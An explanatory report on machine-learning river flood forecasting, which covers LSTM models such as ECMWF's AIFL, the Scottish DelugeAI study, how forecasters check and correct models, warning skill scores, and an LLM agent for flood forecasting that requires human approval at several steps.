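# Human Judgement in AI Flood Warning: Interpreting Forecasts, Issuing Alerts and Earning Trust

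## How a flood warning is made, and what experts want people to do

A flood warning tells people or authorities to expect flooding and to act. It is based on a flood forecast, which predicts how high a river will rise, or how much water it will carry, at a particular place and time. Public agencies usually produce both. Since about 2018, researchers, companies and weather centres have built many machine-learning models that predict river flow from weather data, and some now produce forecasts for rivers across much of the world. Many hydrologists welcome these models, as long as people still interpret the forecasts and issue the warnings.

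### From rain gauge to front door

The earliest information for a flood warning comes from instruments. Rain gauges measure what has already fallen upstream, and stream gauges measure the river's stage, the height of the water above a fixed point. Hydrologists convert stage into flow (the volume of water passing each second) using the shape of the riverbed, which often changes. In *Challenges of Operational River Forecasting*, Pagano, Wood and colleagues (2014) drew on 16 months that Thomas Pagano spent visiting river forecasters in 24 countries. They report that in some offices of the US National Weather Service, most of the hydrologists' work is checking and repairing such records. For example, ultrasonic gauges often register the top of a passing barge instead of the water. A crude filter that deletes sudden spikes would remove the barge readings, but it might also delete a real flash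 flood.

The forecaster then runs a river model on recorded weather up to the present, to estimate how wet the soil is and how much snow lies in the hills, and then runs it forward on a weather forecast. Often this is an ensemble, a set of slightly different forecasts whose spread gives an idea of how uncertain the weather is. The model produces a curve of river flow over the coming hours or days, or a set of curves if the forecast is an ensemble.

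The forecaster's job includes comparing the curve with the gauges, talking to meteorologists, phoning the managers of upstream dams, and allowing for things the model leaves out. Pagano and colleagues give the example of a channel in Giza, Egypt, where floating barrels normally hold back the rubbish on the surface. In a flood, the rubbish blocks the flow under the bridges, and the water backs up into the surrounding neighbourhoods.

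Someone then has to decide whether to issue a warning. In England, according to The Flood Hub, a public-information website, the Environment Agency and the Met Office jointly run a Flood Forecasting Centre that issues a five-day forecast of flood risk for the whole country. Local centres employ Monitoring and Forecasting Duty Officers, who advise on what that forecast means for their area and work with the staff who handle flood warnings. Residents receive a message only after these steps. The time between that message and the flood is the warning's lead time, and each earlier step shortens it.

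An accurate forecast can still lead to a useless warning. A forecast gives a level at a gauge, while a resident needs to know whether water will reach the front door or the underpass on the way to work, perhaps on a stretch of river with no gauge. Someone with local knowledge has to work that out from the forecast. Someone also has to judge how much risk justifies a warning, which no river model can settle. If the ensemble gives a 30 per cent chance that the river will overtop its banks, they must decide whether that is enough to wake a town at three in the morning. Pagano and colleagues point out that a hydrologist who reduces a range of probabilities to one number is in effect deciding how much risk a community should face, perhaps without its consent. The person issuing the warning also needs to know whether the flood is likely to be minor or severe. In *Are we talking just a bit of water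 out of bank?*, Arnal, Anspoks and colleagues (2019) studied how front-line staff in England saw the move to probabilistic forecasts.

### Two ways to turn rainfall into river flow

A process-based model consists of equations for rainfall, soil moisture, runoff and channel flow. Many such models in daily use treat a catchment, the area of land that drains to a point on a river, as a few connected buckets. Rain fills a soil bucket, and evaporation and slow seepage empty it. Once the bucket is full, the excess runs off into the river. Other equations calculate how long the water takes to travel downstream and how much it spreads out on the way.

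The starting state matters so much because the same storm can cause a flood after a wet month but not after a dry one. Suppose the soil can hold 100 mm of water and a storm brings 50 mm of rain. If the soil already holds 80 mm, 30 mm overflows towards the river. If it holds only 20 mm, none does.

Pagano and colleagues found that widely used bucket models had changed little since the 1970s and often amounted to a few hundred lines of code. The models work because hydrologists calibrate them, adjusting quantities such as the bucket's size and how fast it drains until the simulated flow matches several years of records. More elaborate physical models have existed since the 1990s, but by some accounts they have not forecast river flow dramatically better.

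A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, contains no equations for water. It is a neural network for data that come in sequence. It processes the weather record one day at a time and carries a list of numbers, called memory cells, forward from each day to the next. Multipliers between 0 and 1, called gates, control what happens to each of those numbers:

- new memory = (forget gate × old memory) + (input gate × new information)
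- output = output gate × new memory, after squeezing the memory into a fixed range

The forget gate sets how much of its memory the network keeps, from almost none near 0 to almost all near 1. The network recalculates its gates each day from that day's inputs and its own previous output. A stored value can therefore rise over a week of rain and fall over a dry month, much like the water in the soil bucket. The network learns the rule for this from data, whereas a hydrologist wrote the bucket's. During training, an algorithm compares the predicted flow with the measured flow over many years, and often many rivers, and gradually adjusts the network's internal weights to reduce the error.

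One such model is AIFL (Artificial Intelligence for Floods), from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental weather centre. It uses five daily weather variables (precipitation, air temperature, air pressure and two kinds of radiation) and 203 fixed traits of the catchment, such as its slope, soil texture, land cover and population density (Taccari, Tazi and colleagues, 2026, *AIFL*). The model covers a 180-day window that ends ten days in the future, and it predicts the flow for each of those ten days. Extending the window to a full year barely improved accuracy.

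A forecaster supervising a bucket model can see that the soil store looks too dry for the time of year and refill it. The numbers in an LSTM's memory aren't labelled as soil water or any other physical quantity, and the standard design doesn't force the water going in to equal the water coming out, although researchers have built variants that do. A person could also fill some gaps in AIFL's design. It uses measured river flow as its training target but not as an input to the live forecast, so a forecaster who can see this morning's gauge reading has information that the model lacks. And because it averages everything over the catchment, it cannot represent an individual dam, only a general index of how heavily people regulate the river.

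### Where AI forecasting stands in 2026

Google's Flood Hub is the service with the best-known reach, and has no connection with the English website of nearly the same name. By August 2025 it offered forecasts in over 80 countries, including areas that had none before, according to a summary of a Scottish study by White and colleagues. Taccari and colleagues say Google's model set a strong benchmark for rivers without gauges, where a process-based model has no local flow record for calibration.

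AIFL addresses a different weakness. Researchers usually train river models on reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that draws on observations, but a live model has to run on weather forecasts. Forecasts have their own errors and biases, so a network trained only on reanalysis can lose much of its skill. Taccari and colleagues therefore trained AIFL in two stages, first on 40 years of reanalysis for 18,588 river basins, and then on real weather forecasts from 2016 to 2019 for the 2,010 basins that had suitable records. This worked better than training on the forecasts alone or on both kinds of data at once.

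They tested the model on 2,003 basins for the years 2021 to 2024. The median score was 0.66 on the modified Kling–Gupta efficiency, which measures how closely predicted flow follows measured flow and equals 1 for a perfect match. ECMWF's *AIFL* (2026), a blog post about the model, describes this as above the level hydrologists generally consider satisfactory. AIFL matched or beat Google's model at 43 per cent of more than 1,200 shared stations.

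These are good results, but they are weaker evidence of skill at predicting floods than they may seem. The Kling–Gupta score covers every day in the record, and most days have no flood. The test also used rivers that had already appeared in the training data, and it favoured large catchments because they had the most complete recent records.

ECMWF presents machine learning as a complement to the process-based models behind the European and Global Flood Awareness Systems, which it has supported for over 15 years. AI can also be used one step earlier, in the weather forecast. ECMWF's machine-learning weather model, AIFS, is fully operational, so forecasters may soon be using process-based river models that run on AI-generated rainfall forecasts, or systems that use AI for both the weather and the river.

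### Hits, misses and false alarms

To judge a warning service one has to count events. A hit is a flood that the service warned of, a miss is a flood that came without a warning, and a false alarm is a warning with no flood after it. Three scores combine these counts:

- Hit rate = hits / (hits + misses), the share of floods that had a warning.
- False alarm ratio = false alarms / (hits + false alarms), the share of warnings that no flood followed.
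- Critical success index (CSI) = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms), a single figure that penalises both kinds of error.

If a river floods ten times, a cautious service that warns of six of the floods and never raises a false alarm has a hit rate of 0.6, a false alarm ratio of 0 and a CSI of 0.6. A less cautious service that warns of nine of the floods but also raises 11 false alarms has a hit rate of 0.9, a false alarm ratio of 0.55 and a CSI of 9/21, or 0.43. The first service has the higher CSI, even though it left people without a warning in four floods, because the index counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Anyone who quotes a CSI accepts that weighting, usually without saying so. Someone whose house floods might think a miss is worse, while a hospital that has evacuated its patients three times for nothing might think a false alarm is worse.

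AIFL resembles the cautious service. ECMWF found that it gave no false alarms for floods up to the 50-year level, meaning a flood with a 2 per cent chance of happening in any given year. The trade-off was that it missed some floods, especially the rarest. It can also signal floods early. When Storm Henk flooded parts of Belgium in January 2024, AIFL showed a clear signal at the Straimont gauge up to six days before the peak of a roughly 20-year flood.

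A person who supervises a model like this one gains little by double-checking its alerts, since nearly all of them are right. It is more useful, but much harder, to look for floods when the model has issued no alert. If a model were instead tuned to catch nearly every flood, with more false alarms, its supervisor would mostly need to check its alerts. ECMWF scored the model's signals, not warnings sent to the public, and the scores could be quite different once a duty officer had decided which signals to act on.

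### In the loop and over the loop

Forecasting agencies differ considerably in how closely their staff control the model. Pagano and colleagues contrast hydrologists who actively control the model with those who oversee it.

The US National Weather Service, as they describe it, is a clear example of active control. Its forecasters use their expertise to change the model's internal state and parameters by hand. Hydrologists call this a run-time modification, a term that also covers changes to the inputs. UCAR, a US consortium for atmospheric research, calls the arrangement "forecaster-in-the-loop". Before each forecast, experts adjust the model until its simulation of the recent past matches the gauge readings. If the simulated river level is too low this morning, the forecaster might add water to the model's soil store or raise the recorded rainfall used as input before running the model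 forward.

With a forecaster over the loop, the system runs by itself while the forecaster supervises and steps in when needed. Weather forecasting made this change about three decades ago, according to UCAR's *The OverTheLoop Streamflow* project page. Meteorologists stopped building forecasts by hand and began interpreting the output of automated models and turning it into advice for the public. UCAR wants river forecasting to try the same, but concedes that experience with it is still limited. In 2014, Pagano and colleagues already described the European and Global Flood Awareness Systems as almost completely automated. Both systems provide output to technical users such as national forecasters and disaster relief organisations, and turning it into a warning still takes local information about who and what would flood. Other European services are only partly automated. Their forecasters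 tend to adjust the model's inputs or outputs and leave corrections to its internal state to software.

Forecasters can add value more easily under active control than under oversight, because they can fix a fault where it arises. But active control fits badly with ensembles and statistical correction. A forecaster doesn't have time to adjust 50 model runs by hand, and a model's typical errors are hard to correct when a different person alters the model in a different way each morning. Pagano and colleagues think US forecasters' attachment to manual changes has also slowed the development of automated alternatives. An LSTM pushes an agency towards oversight even if the agency would prefer active control, because the LSTM's memory has no labelled soil store for a forecaster to adjust.

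All of this concerns the forecast, which can be automated separately from the decision to issue a warning. A service can run its river model without human intervention and still have an officer decide on every warning. In principle, forecasters could also adjust the model by hand while software sends a warning whenever the predicted level crosses a threshold. So an agency's promise to keep people "in the loop" is vague unless the agency specifies which part of the process it means.

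### What the DelugeAI study found

The fullest recent statement of what flood experts want people to do comes from *Exploring the use of Artificial Intelligence for flood forecasting in Scotland* (White, Bertram and colleagues, 2025), which reports the results of a study called DelugeAI. The Scottish Environment Protection Agency (SEPA), which forecasts floods and issues warnings in Scotland, commissioned the study to find out how it might use AI. The University of Strathclyde led the work, and Scotland's Centre of Expertise for Waters (CREW) paid for it. The main parts of the study were a literature review, an expert workshop and a feasibility exercise.

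The review found 1,845 papers on AI and flood forecasting, 70 per cent of them from 2020 or later. Most were about replacing or complementing conventional forecasts. Few were about warnings, and even those tended to focus on making forecasts faster or more accurate, so the team found it hard to tell AI that informs a warning from AI that issues one. The team could not screen so many papers individually and expected many to be irrelevant.

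A separate review of AI in early warning for all kinds of natural hazards, *The role of artificial intelligence for early warning systems* (Tiggeloven, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2025), found the same imbalance. It sorted 324 papers by the part of the warning process they dealt with. About 55 per cent concerned knowledge of risks and 38 per cent monitoring and forecasting, while only 6 per cent dealt with communicating warnings and 1 per cent with preparing for and responding to them. AI researchers have therefore barely studied the step that experts most want left to people.

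The online workshop on 23 April 2025 brought together over 35 specialists from universities, government and industry. They agreed that hybrid methods, which combine machine learning with conventional hydrological models, give better forecasts, and that AI can speed up much routine work. They also agreed that human expertise must stay central to interpreting forecasts and issuing warnings. CREW's account includes some individual views. Michael Butts of the Danish Meteorological Institute said that AI can support human decisions in flood warning but not replace them. Steven Ramsdale of the UK Met Office described a machine-learning tool that highlights where and when a severe weather warning may be needed and leaves the final decision to a forecaster. Jan Verkade of the Dutch research institute Deltares said that agencies are under growing pressure to adopt AI but lack clear guidance on how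 to do it well.

Speakers at the workshop wanted a "human in the loop" to interpret forecasts and make informed decisions. A river forecaster would normally call that being "over the loop", because the person interprets the model's output and does not have to change the model itself. Much of the speakers' agreement may depend on this looser use of "in the loop", which can cover both a hydrologist who rebuilds the forecast each morning and an officer who only approves it.

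The workshop's conclusion is the considered opinion of people who know the work, several of them from agencies that run flood and weather services. But nobody at the workshop compared warnings issued by people with warnings from an automatic system, and the study was not set up to do so. Some participants also work for organisations whose forecasters' jobs are at issue. Service designers therefore have reason to look for other evidence, though not to dismiss the participants' view.

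The claim that AI cannot replace human judgement also varies in strength. In the body of their report, White and colleagues write that AI tools "cannot yet replace forecaster judgement", while their executive summary refers to the "irreplaceable role" of human judgement. In the University of Strathclyde press release *Strathclyde leads pioneering AI project to enhance flood forecasting in Scotland*, SEPA's lead specialist Michael Cranston says that AI "will never replace professional judgement". Better tools could overturn the first claim, because it depends on how well AI performed in 2025. Cranston's claim needs a basis other than performance, such as a view about who ought to be responsible.

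### The score for warnings

"Warnings and response" scored highest of the seven possible uses of AI in the feasibility exercise. Experts scored each use from 1 to 5 on five criteria, and the team combined the scores using weights agreed with SEPA and other stakeholders.

| Use of AI | Technical (30%) | Flood resilience (25%) | Cost (20%) | Deployment (15%) | Sustainability and ethics (10%) | Total |
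|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings and response | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.4 |
| Better weather inputs | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.3 |
| Decision support | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Model calibration | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3.1 |
| Replacing the forecast model | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3.1 |
| Monitoring | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.95 |
| Hybrid forecasting | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2.85 |

The experts wanted people to stay central to issuing warnings, but warnings ranked first in the scoring of where to start using AI. Hybrid forecasting, the approach the workshop liked most, ranked last.

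Part of the conflict comes from a label that covers two different things. White and colleagues describe the "warnings and response" stage of flood forecasting as the automation of the warning and response system, with road closures as an example. In the list of options that the experts scored, it appears as "warning communication optimization". A duty officer can still have full control over the decision to warn if software only helps to word a message or send it to the right streets, but not if the software closes the road. The score of 3.4 is for the communication option, so it is not evidence of support for automatic warnings.

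The lead is also small. Warnings scored lowest of the seven options on technical merit but scored 4 on every other criterion. If technical merit had counted for a little over a third of the total instead of 30 per cent, better weather inputs would have come first. White and colleagues caution that the outcome depends on the chosen weights and suggest repeating the exercise with different stakeholders.

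Some of the tension is real, however. The team advises SEPA to begin with warnings and decision support within one to two years, through low-risk pilots under human oversight. Workshop participants' ideas for the first year included software that learns from past decisions when to close road barriers. They also suggested a system that summarises the forecast and the required procedures, then requires a person's approval before moving to the next stage, such as issuing a warning. A person would still formally issue the warning, but whether their judgement remains central depends on how much time, information and freedom to refuse the job gives them.

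### Four claims inside one position

Experts give different kinds of reasons for saying that human judgement must stay central, and evidence for one reason may be irrelevant to another.

**People catch model errors.** A forecaster can see the barge at the gauge or phone the dam, and then correct a wrong forecast. This claim about accuracy can be tested by comparing forecasts before and after a person has worked on them, or by comparing forecasters with machine-learning models. *Keeping humans in the loop improves flood forecasting*, an Eos article, covers a California and Nevada study that made the second comparison. A fair test has to count the good forecasts that people made worse as well as the bad ones they corrected.

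**People make better warning decisions.** Someone who improves the forecast may still warn too late, or hold back after a recent false alarm. People can also be excellent judges of when a town needs to evacuate without ever working on the model. The right test is to compare people's warnings with automatic ones on hit rates, false alarm ratios and lead times. This comparison matters in practice because France already sends some flood warnings automatically.

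**Someone must be answerable.** If a warning fails and people die, the public will want a person or an agency to explain why. Accuracy scores can't settle this claim, because it would hold even if software issued better warnings than any duty officer. It is possible to examine whether the person who is supposed to answer for a warning had any real control over it. However, Pagano and colleagues write that forecasters who fear blame tend to stick to standard procedures and avoid newer methods that might be more accurate.

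Workshop participants linked human expertise to public trust, which matters because a warning can't protect people who ignore it. But the participants came from agencies, universities, consultancies and other technical bodies, and the list of attendees includes no group that represents people at risk of flooding. Learning what residents think of a warning from AI, and whether they would act on it, requires asking them.

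## Checking and correcting an AI river forecast

Long before machine learning, river forecasters had a routine for noticing and correcting a model's errors, which they designed around process-based models. Most of their methods for noticing errors also work with an LSTM. Correcting errors is harder, because some of the forecasters' usual tools adjust parts of a model that an LSTM doesn't have.

### The forecaster's routine

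The US National Weather Service's *River Forecast Center Operations* (2021) describes the work at the service's 13 river forecast centres. The centres are normally staffed 16 hours a day, and up to 24 when they expect moderate flooding or worse.

The routine starts with the data. Specialists merge rain gauge, radar and satellite measurements into one map of the rain that has fallen, and they adjust the national rainfall forecast where they think it is wrong. If a river gauge breaks, they can enter an estimated level, coded as an estimate. Before and during high water, they try to stay in touch with the crews who measure the flow in the field. Pagano and colleagues found that hydrologists' automatic data checks, where they had any, tested for little more than absurdities such as negative rainfall, readings beyond a set limit and sudden jumps. The typical forecaster incorporated hundreds of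 observations into each forecast by hand.

Next, the forecaster runs the model up to the present and compares its simulated flow with the gauge readings. If the two disagree, the forecaster has to find the cause, which often isn't clear from the comparison alone. In his slides *Operational Perspectives on Hydrologic Model Data Assimilation*, Rob Hartman, head of the California-Nevada River Forecast Center, describes a mismatch with three possible causes: the model's soil is too wet, its rainfall is too high, or it has treated snow as rain. Each calls for a different correction, and Hartman relies on the hydrologist's expertise to choose.

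Other evidence can help narrow down the cause of the error. If the simulated river was already too high for weeks before the storm, the model's soil store is a likely cause. If forecasts for neighbouring catchments went wrong on the same afternoon, the rainfall map is more suspect. If only the forecasts for mountain catchments are wrong, the cause may be snow.

The forecaster then makes the correction, reruns the model and checks the new curve against the gauge. Hartman warns that a better match with the recent past doesn't guarantee a better forecast, so it also helps to look at other models. Taccari and colleagues compared AIFL with Google's model at 1,218 stations. AIFL scored below zero, which is very poor, at 125 of them. Google's model also did poorly at 44 of those 125 but had moderate to high skill at the rest. A forecaster who could see both models would therefore often have been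 warned that something was wrong with AIFL. Agreement between models is weaker evidence, since two models that run on the same rainfall forecast can be wrong together.

### Run-time modifications

Forecasters have long corrected their river models. The National Weather Service's *Program FCST Function FCEXEC Run Time Modifications (MODs)* (2008), a manual for its older forecasting software, lists 47 commands for changing a model during live forecasting. The software has changed since, but forecasters still make the same kinds of edits. They most often change the rainfall, the soil moisture and the shape of the unit hydrograph, according to *Techniques to evaluate the modifier process of National Weather Service flood forecasts* (Zhu, Wasti and colleagues, 2021).

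A unit hydrograph is a curve that shows how one unit of runoff passes the gauge over time. The model multiplies it by the amount of runoff to predict the flood. This method assumes the rain fell evenly over the whole catchment and at a steady rate. If a storm hits only the lower end of the valley, the water has a shorter distance to travel, and a forecaster can shift the curve so the peak arrives earlier.

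Before correcting a bias in a model, a forecaster needs to know why it is there. Zhu and colleagues explain that the service prioritises accuracy at high flows, so it tolerates a soil model that is systematically too wet rather than risk underestimating floods. A forecaster who corrects the soil moisture without knowing this may remove a safety margin.

Other commands switch precipitation between rain and snow, change the amount of water in the snowpack, override the flow from a reservoir, or shift the rating curve, which converts river level into flow.

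The manual also sets rules for edits. Each edit has a date or range of dates so that it doesn't stay in effect by accident, and a change to a forecast value shouldn't override a later observation. But if the forecaster saves the model's state after an edit, the next run starts from that altered state. Multipliers also compound, so two edits that each raise the same rainfall by half increase it to 2.25 times the original.

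Hartman warns that an adjustment that improves the forecast for the next few hours may spoil the forecast for next week. For example, forecasters who suspect that snow is melting faster than the model predicts can change its melt factor. Hartman accepts this for the period already observed but calls it "very risky" for the days ahead. Zhu and colleagues, who studied four catchments in the Ohio River Valley, doubt that adjustments systematically improve flood forecasts.

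### What a forecaster can change in an LSTM

A forecaster using an LSTM can still check the gauges, compare the curves and look for a cause, but the process is different when the cause lies inside the model.

| Suspected problem | Edit to a process-based model | Closest option with an LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall input is too low | Raise the rainfall | Raise the rainfall |
| Soil is wetter than the model assumes | Add water to the soil store | Raise past rainfall, or feed in recent flows |
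| Snow is falling as rain | Switch the precipitation type | Raise the temperature input |
| Water will arrive sooner than usual | Shift the unit hydrograph | Shift the output by hand |
| A dam will release water | Enter the planned flow | Add the release to the output, unless the model takes releases as input |

Most of the options in the last column are indirect. A forecaster could raise last month's rainfall to imitate wetter soil, but couldn't see how much wetter the soil had become. The edit might also affect other things the network had learned to associate with a rainy month.

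*HydroTuring* (2026) tests river models with 37 physics checks. One LSTM reported only runoff and river flow, so 26 of the checks could not be applied, and nobody could tell whether the network obeyed the physics they cover. On the remaining checks, it got some things right, such as producing more runoff from a wetter catchment. But when the testers gave it two years without rain, its predicted river flow never fell below a minimum it had learned from its training rivers. These tests used the published network with an adapter for the test data, so the full forecasting system could behave differently.

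**Editing the rainfall** is the most familiar option, but it can go wrong in a way particular to machine learning. AIFL's record of past weather consists of one-day-ahead forecasts instead of measurements, and its second stage of training adapted the network to their biases. On New Zealand's Hokitika River, where the forecast rainfall peaks were too high, the network learned to produce less flow from them. If a forecaster replaced those forecasts with accurate gauge readings, the network would still correct for the overestimate, and the river forecast could get worse.

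**Feeding in recent flows** corrects a forecast without anyone having to find the cause of the error. Saint-Fleur, Gaume and colleagues (2026), in *Testing discharge assimilation strategies to enhance short-range AI-based operational rainfall–runoff forecasts*, used a small additional neural network to test three ways of doing this in US catchments. The first predicted flow from the weather and recent gauge readings alone. The second also used the original model's forecast, and the third predicted that model's error so it could be removed. When the researchers assumed perfect weather forecasts, adding recent flows consistently improved a process-based model, but it improved the LSTM mainly at short lead times and in places where the LSTM's original forecasts were poor.

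The results changed when Saint-Fleur and colleagues used ensembles of possible weather. The small network that used recent flows then did better than the LSTM, whose ensembles were too narrow even when the input came from a wide range of past weather. If 48 of 50 LSTM runs stay below the flood level, a forecaster who reads the spread as a measure of doubt would put the chance of a flood at 4 per cent, but the real chance may be well above that.

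**Blending** means averaging the LSTM's forecast with those of other models. This often reduces error, but it can also hide a useful disagreement between the models. If an LSTM predicts a peak of 150 cubic metres per second and a process-based model predicts 250, the average of 200 is below a flood threshold of 220. The forecaster would do better to find out why one model predicts a flood.

A forecaster can always **overrule the output** by writing down a different number. This is quick, and it may be the only choice when a bridge is blocked or a levee has failed. But it gives the least protection against a bad hunch, because the new number doesn't have to be consistent with any model of where the water came from. Explanation methods may help a forecaster judge whether to overrule.

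### Errors to look for

The most worrying error is underestimating a flood bigger than those in the training data. Part of the reason lies in the LSTM's arithmetic. In a standard design, the last step adds up the network's outputs:

- predicted flow = constant + (weight 1 × output 1) + (weight 2 × output 2) + …

An LSTM predicts flow by adding a constant to a weighted sum of its units' outputs, each of which lies between −1 and 1. Training fixes the constant and the weights, so the prediction can't exceed the constant plus the sum of the weights' sizes, however hard it rains. In *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) calculated this ceiling for an LSTM trained on 196 Swiss catchments. It was 73 mm of runoff a day, although the training data included a day with 183 mm. The predicted flow also levelled off as they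 made the rain more extreme, so a smaller share of the rain reached the river. In reality, that share would tend to grow as the ground became saturated.

The ceiling depends on the weights, so it differs between networks, and larger training sets may raise it. Hybrid models are another possible remedy. *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model* (2025) found that they performed about as well as an LSTM in most cases, but in the most extreme cases their errors were slightly lower and their predicted peaks were higher.

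AIFL detected few large floods when Taccari and colleagues tested it, counting a flood as detected only if the model predicted it on exactly the right day. With thresholds based on the model's own past simulations, it detected 39 per cent of floods at the 1.5-year level, 14 per cent at the 5-year level and none at the 10-year level or above. Taccari and colleagues give the figure for 50-year floods as a third in their conclusion, but as zero in their table of results. AIFL's lack of false alarms for the rarest floods is little reassurance, because a model that hardly ever predicts such floods has few chances to raise false alarms about them.

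The choice of threshold also affects how many alerts count as false. When Taccari and colleagues used thresholds from the gauge records instead, 58 per cent of AIFL's signals were false even at the 1.5-year level. A supervisor who compares the model's output with gauge-based thresholds therefore has good reason to check its alerts as well as look for floods it has missed. The choice can also greatly change how severe a flood appears, as in Storm Henk, when the peak at Straimont counted as a flood of 20 years or more on the model's scale but only about a 5-year flood on the gauge's.

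Switching from reanalysis to live weather forecasts also introduces error. AIFL's two-stage training, meant to reduce this error, greatly improved results for some rivers where the model had been failing badly, and the average Kling–Gupta score rose from 0.21 to 0.44. But the median fell slightly, and the score dropped by more than 0.1 in about 23 per cent of basins, so an agency can't assume that the training has helped on its own river.

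The remedy also used only one-day-ahead forecasts. AIFL's median score fell from 0.66 with weather forecasts one day ahead to 0.22 with those ten days ahead, mostly because of timing errors. Before Storm Henk, the forecast from 27 December missed the flood because the weather model had predicted hardly any rain at first and then a late peak. Skill with the river model would not have fixed that, but a meteorologist who doubted the rainfall forecast might have.

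Gauge errors are more dangerous when a forecast model uses recent flows. If ice or debris blocks a channel, the water behind it rises even though no more is flowing downstream. The rating curve will convert the higher level into a higher flow, and the model may carry that error into its forecast. Freezing can also break the sensor. A camera or a call to someone near the river can quickly show whether the channel is blocked or the sensor is broken.

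River flow below a dam is harder to forecast because releases depend on an operator's decisions as well as the weather. *Towards Operational Streamflow Forecasting in the Limpopo River Basin* (2026) tested an LSTM at a station just below a South African dam. Adding data on dam releases raised the model's Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency by 0.103. On this score, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average flow. If an agency can't get release data in time for the model, the forecaster still has to phone the dam's operator.

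### When 20 mm of rain decides the warning

A small invented example shows how much can depend on one edit. Suppose a catchment covers 200 square kilometres, and half of the rain that falls on it runs off into the river. The flood rises and falls in a straight-sided triangle over 12 hours, or 43,200 seconds. Then:

- flood volume = rainfall × 0.5 × catchment area
- peak flow = 2 × flood volume / flood duration

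The weather forecast predicts 40 mm of rain. That produces 20 mm of runoff, or 4 million cubic metres of water, and a peak flow of about 185 m³/s. The river floods at 220 m³/s, so nobody would issue a warning.

Gauges in the hills have already recorded 45 mm and the radar shows more rain on the way, so the forecaster changes the storm total to 60 mm. This raises the forecast volume to 6 million cubic metres and the peak to about 278 m³/s, well above the threshold. If 60 mm does fall, the edited forecast will have correctly predicted a threshold crossing that the original missed.

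But the gauges might have been wrong, or the rain might have stopped at the ridge. If the storm brings only 40 mm, the same edit produces a false alarm. A forecaster can also cancel a warning that people needed by cutting a correct forecast of 60 mm to 40 mm because the model "always runs high". The river reaches its threshold at about 47.5 mm of rain, so even a modest adjustment can change the decision.

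The edit can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. Suppose 40 mm fell, but the ground was so wet that three quarters of it ran off. The river would still peak at 278 m³/s, so the forecaster's entry of 60 mm would seem correct, even though the real error was the model's assumption that only half the rain runs off. If another 40 mm fell the next day on equally wet ground, a model that kept this assumption would predict a peak of only 185 m³/s.

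An LSTM might respond quite differently to the extra 20 mm, especially if its predicted flow levels off in heavy rain as it did in the Swiss study. A daily time step can also hide a short flood. AIFL predicts average flow for a whole day, and this 12-hour flood would average only about 69 m³/s over 24 hours, even with 60 mm of rain. A forecaster who compared that figure with the 220 m³/s threshold would see no sign of a flood.

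### Community HydroAgent

Forecasters learn this kind of judgement over years, and much of it never gets written down. In *Community HydroAgent*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried to turn it into instructions that an AI agent can follow. In their system, written rules set out each task, a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) interprets the particular storm, and ordinary software does the calculations, including river flow.

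The system works in five steps:

1. Before any flood, software sorts past floods into five sizes and calibrates a process-based model separately for each.
2. When a storm approaches, software scores past floods for their similarity to it, and the language model turns the five closest matches into a likely range for the flood's peak and volume.
3. Software runs all five versions of the river model and picks one whose results fit those ranges.
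4. The system updates the forecast as new rainfall and flow readings arrive.
5. It drafts the warning bulletin.

It pauses for a forecaster's approval after the second, third and fourth steps. The similarity score is out of 13: three points for total rainfall and two each for the storm's duration, its most intense burst, the type of event, the wetness of the ground and the starting flow. Operational forecasters on the research team chose these weights. Another rule rejects any forecast in which the river carries away less than 5 per cent or more than 110 per cent of the rain. The upper limit exceeds 100 per cent because snowmelt can add water and rain measurements are uncertain.

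Yang and colleagues mainly tested the system on the South Yamhill River in Oregon. For a March 2022 storm with 120 mm of rain, the system predicted a peak of 220 to 330 m³/s, and the river reached 294. The software also used this range to select a different version of the river model, which cut the error in the peak from 15 per cent to about 1 per cent.

In ten of 14 floods from 2020 to 2024, the predicted range contained the peak or missed it by no more than 5 per cent. The resulting forecasts had a median Kling–Gupta score of 0.82, which dropped to 0.68 when the researchers replaced the language model's range with the full spread of the five similar floods. In a larger test on 129 floods, five language models scored between 0.72 and 0.75, compared with 0.66 without a language model. These results suggest that the language model's reasoning helps, but the full spread is a crude alternative,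 and a simple formula for narrowing it might have worked as well.

The forecasts also varied between runs. Yang and colleagues ran each of the 14 floods ten times with the same language model, GPT-5.4. Half of the floods had identical forecasts every time. For the others, the gap between the best and worst score ranged from 0.11 to 0.72. In the flood with the widest gap, two of the ten runs included the settings for the largest class of flood, and the score fell from 0.67 to −0.05. Eight newer language models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, showed no clear improvement, with typical scores of 0.67 to 0.80 compared with 0.79 for GPT-5.4.

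The system did much worse on two other rivers. On the Smith River in California, choosing a model version from the predicted ranges lowered the median score from 0.63 to 0.56. On the Mission River in semi-arid Texas, the predicted range missed the peak in all eight floods. Yang and colleagues conclude that each river needs its own rules and local knowledge.

Even in Oregon, all five language models had their lowest success rates on the largest class of floods. They badly underestimated a 1996 flood that was nearly twice as large as any other on record. The method reasons from similar past floods, so it struggles when there are none.

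Yang and colleagues have not yet tested the system during a live flood season. Their comparisons measure the language model's contribution but not that of the three human reviews, and they did not compare the system with a human forecaster. The system is a promising way to record and organise expertise, but there is no evidence yet that it can match an experienced forecaster under pressure.

### Which parts of the skill still need a person

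Much of the routine work doesn't seem to need a person every time. Software can look up similar floods, choose between calibrated models and update a forecast with recent flows. For flash floods it may have to, because Hartman notes that there is no time for manual analysis. Software also doesn't get tired, and Hartman lists the forecaster's mental state as a source of uncertainty, along with errors in the rainfall and the model.

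The case for involving a person is stronger when important information isn't in the data, such as a dam operator's plans for the next hour or debris piled up against a bridge. An agency could supply some of this information to the software, for example by requiring dams to report planned releases automatically. But somebody first has to realise that the information matters, and it is hard to list everything that could block a river.

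Finding the cause of a mismatch is partly a job for the agent and partly one for people. Community HydroAgent can follow rules for familiar situations, but people wrote those rules, and the rules didn't transfer well to other rivers. The LSTM and the agent are both weakest in unprecedented floods. People may be needed most then, although few forecasters have seen such a flood either. They can still notice when rain gauge readings are far outside the range of the model's training data, and treat a reassuring forecast with suspicion.

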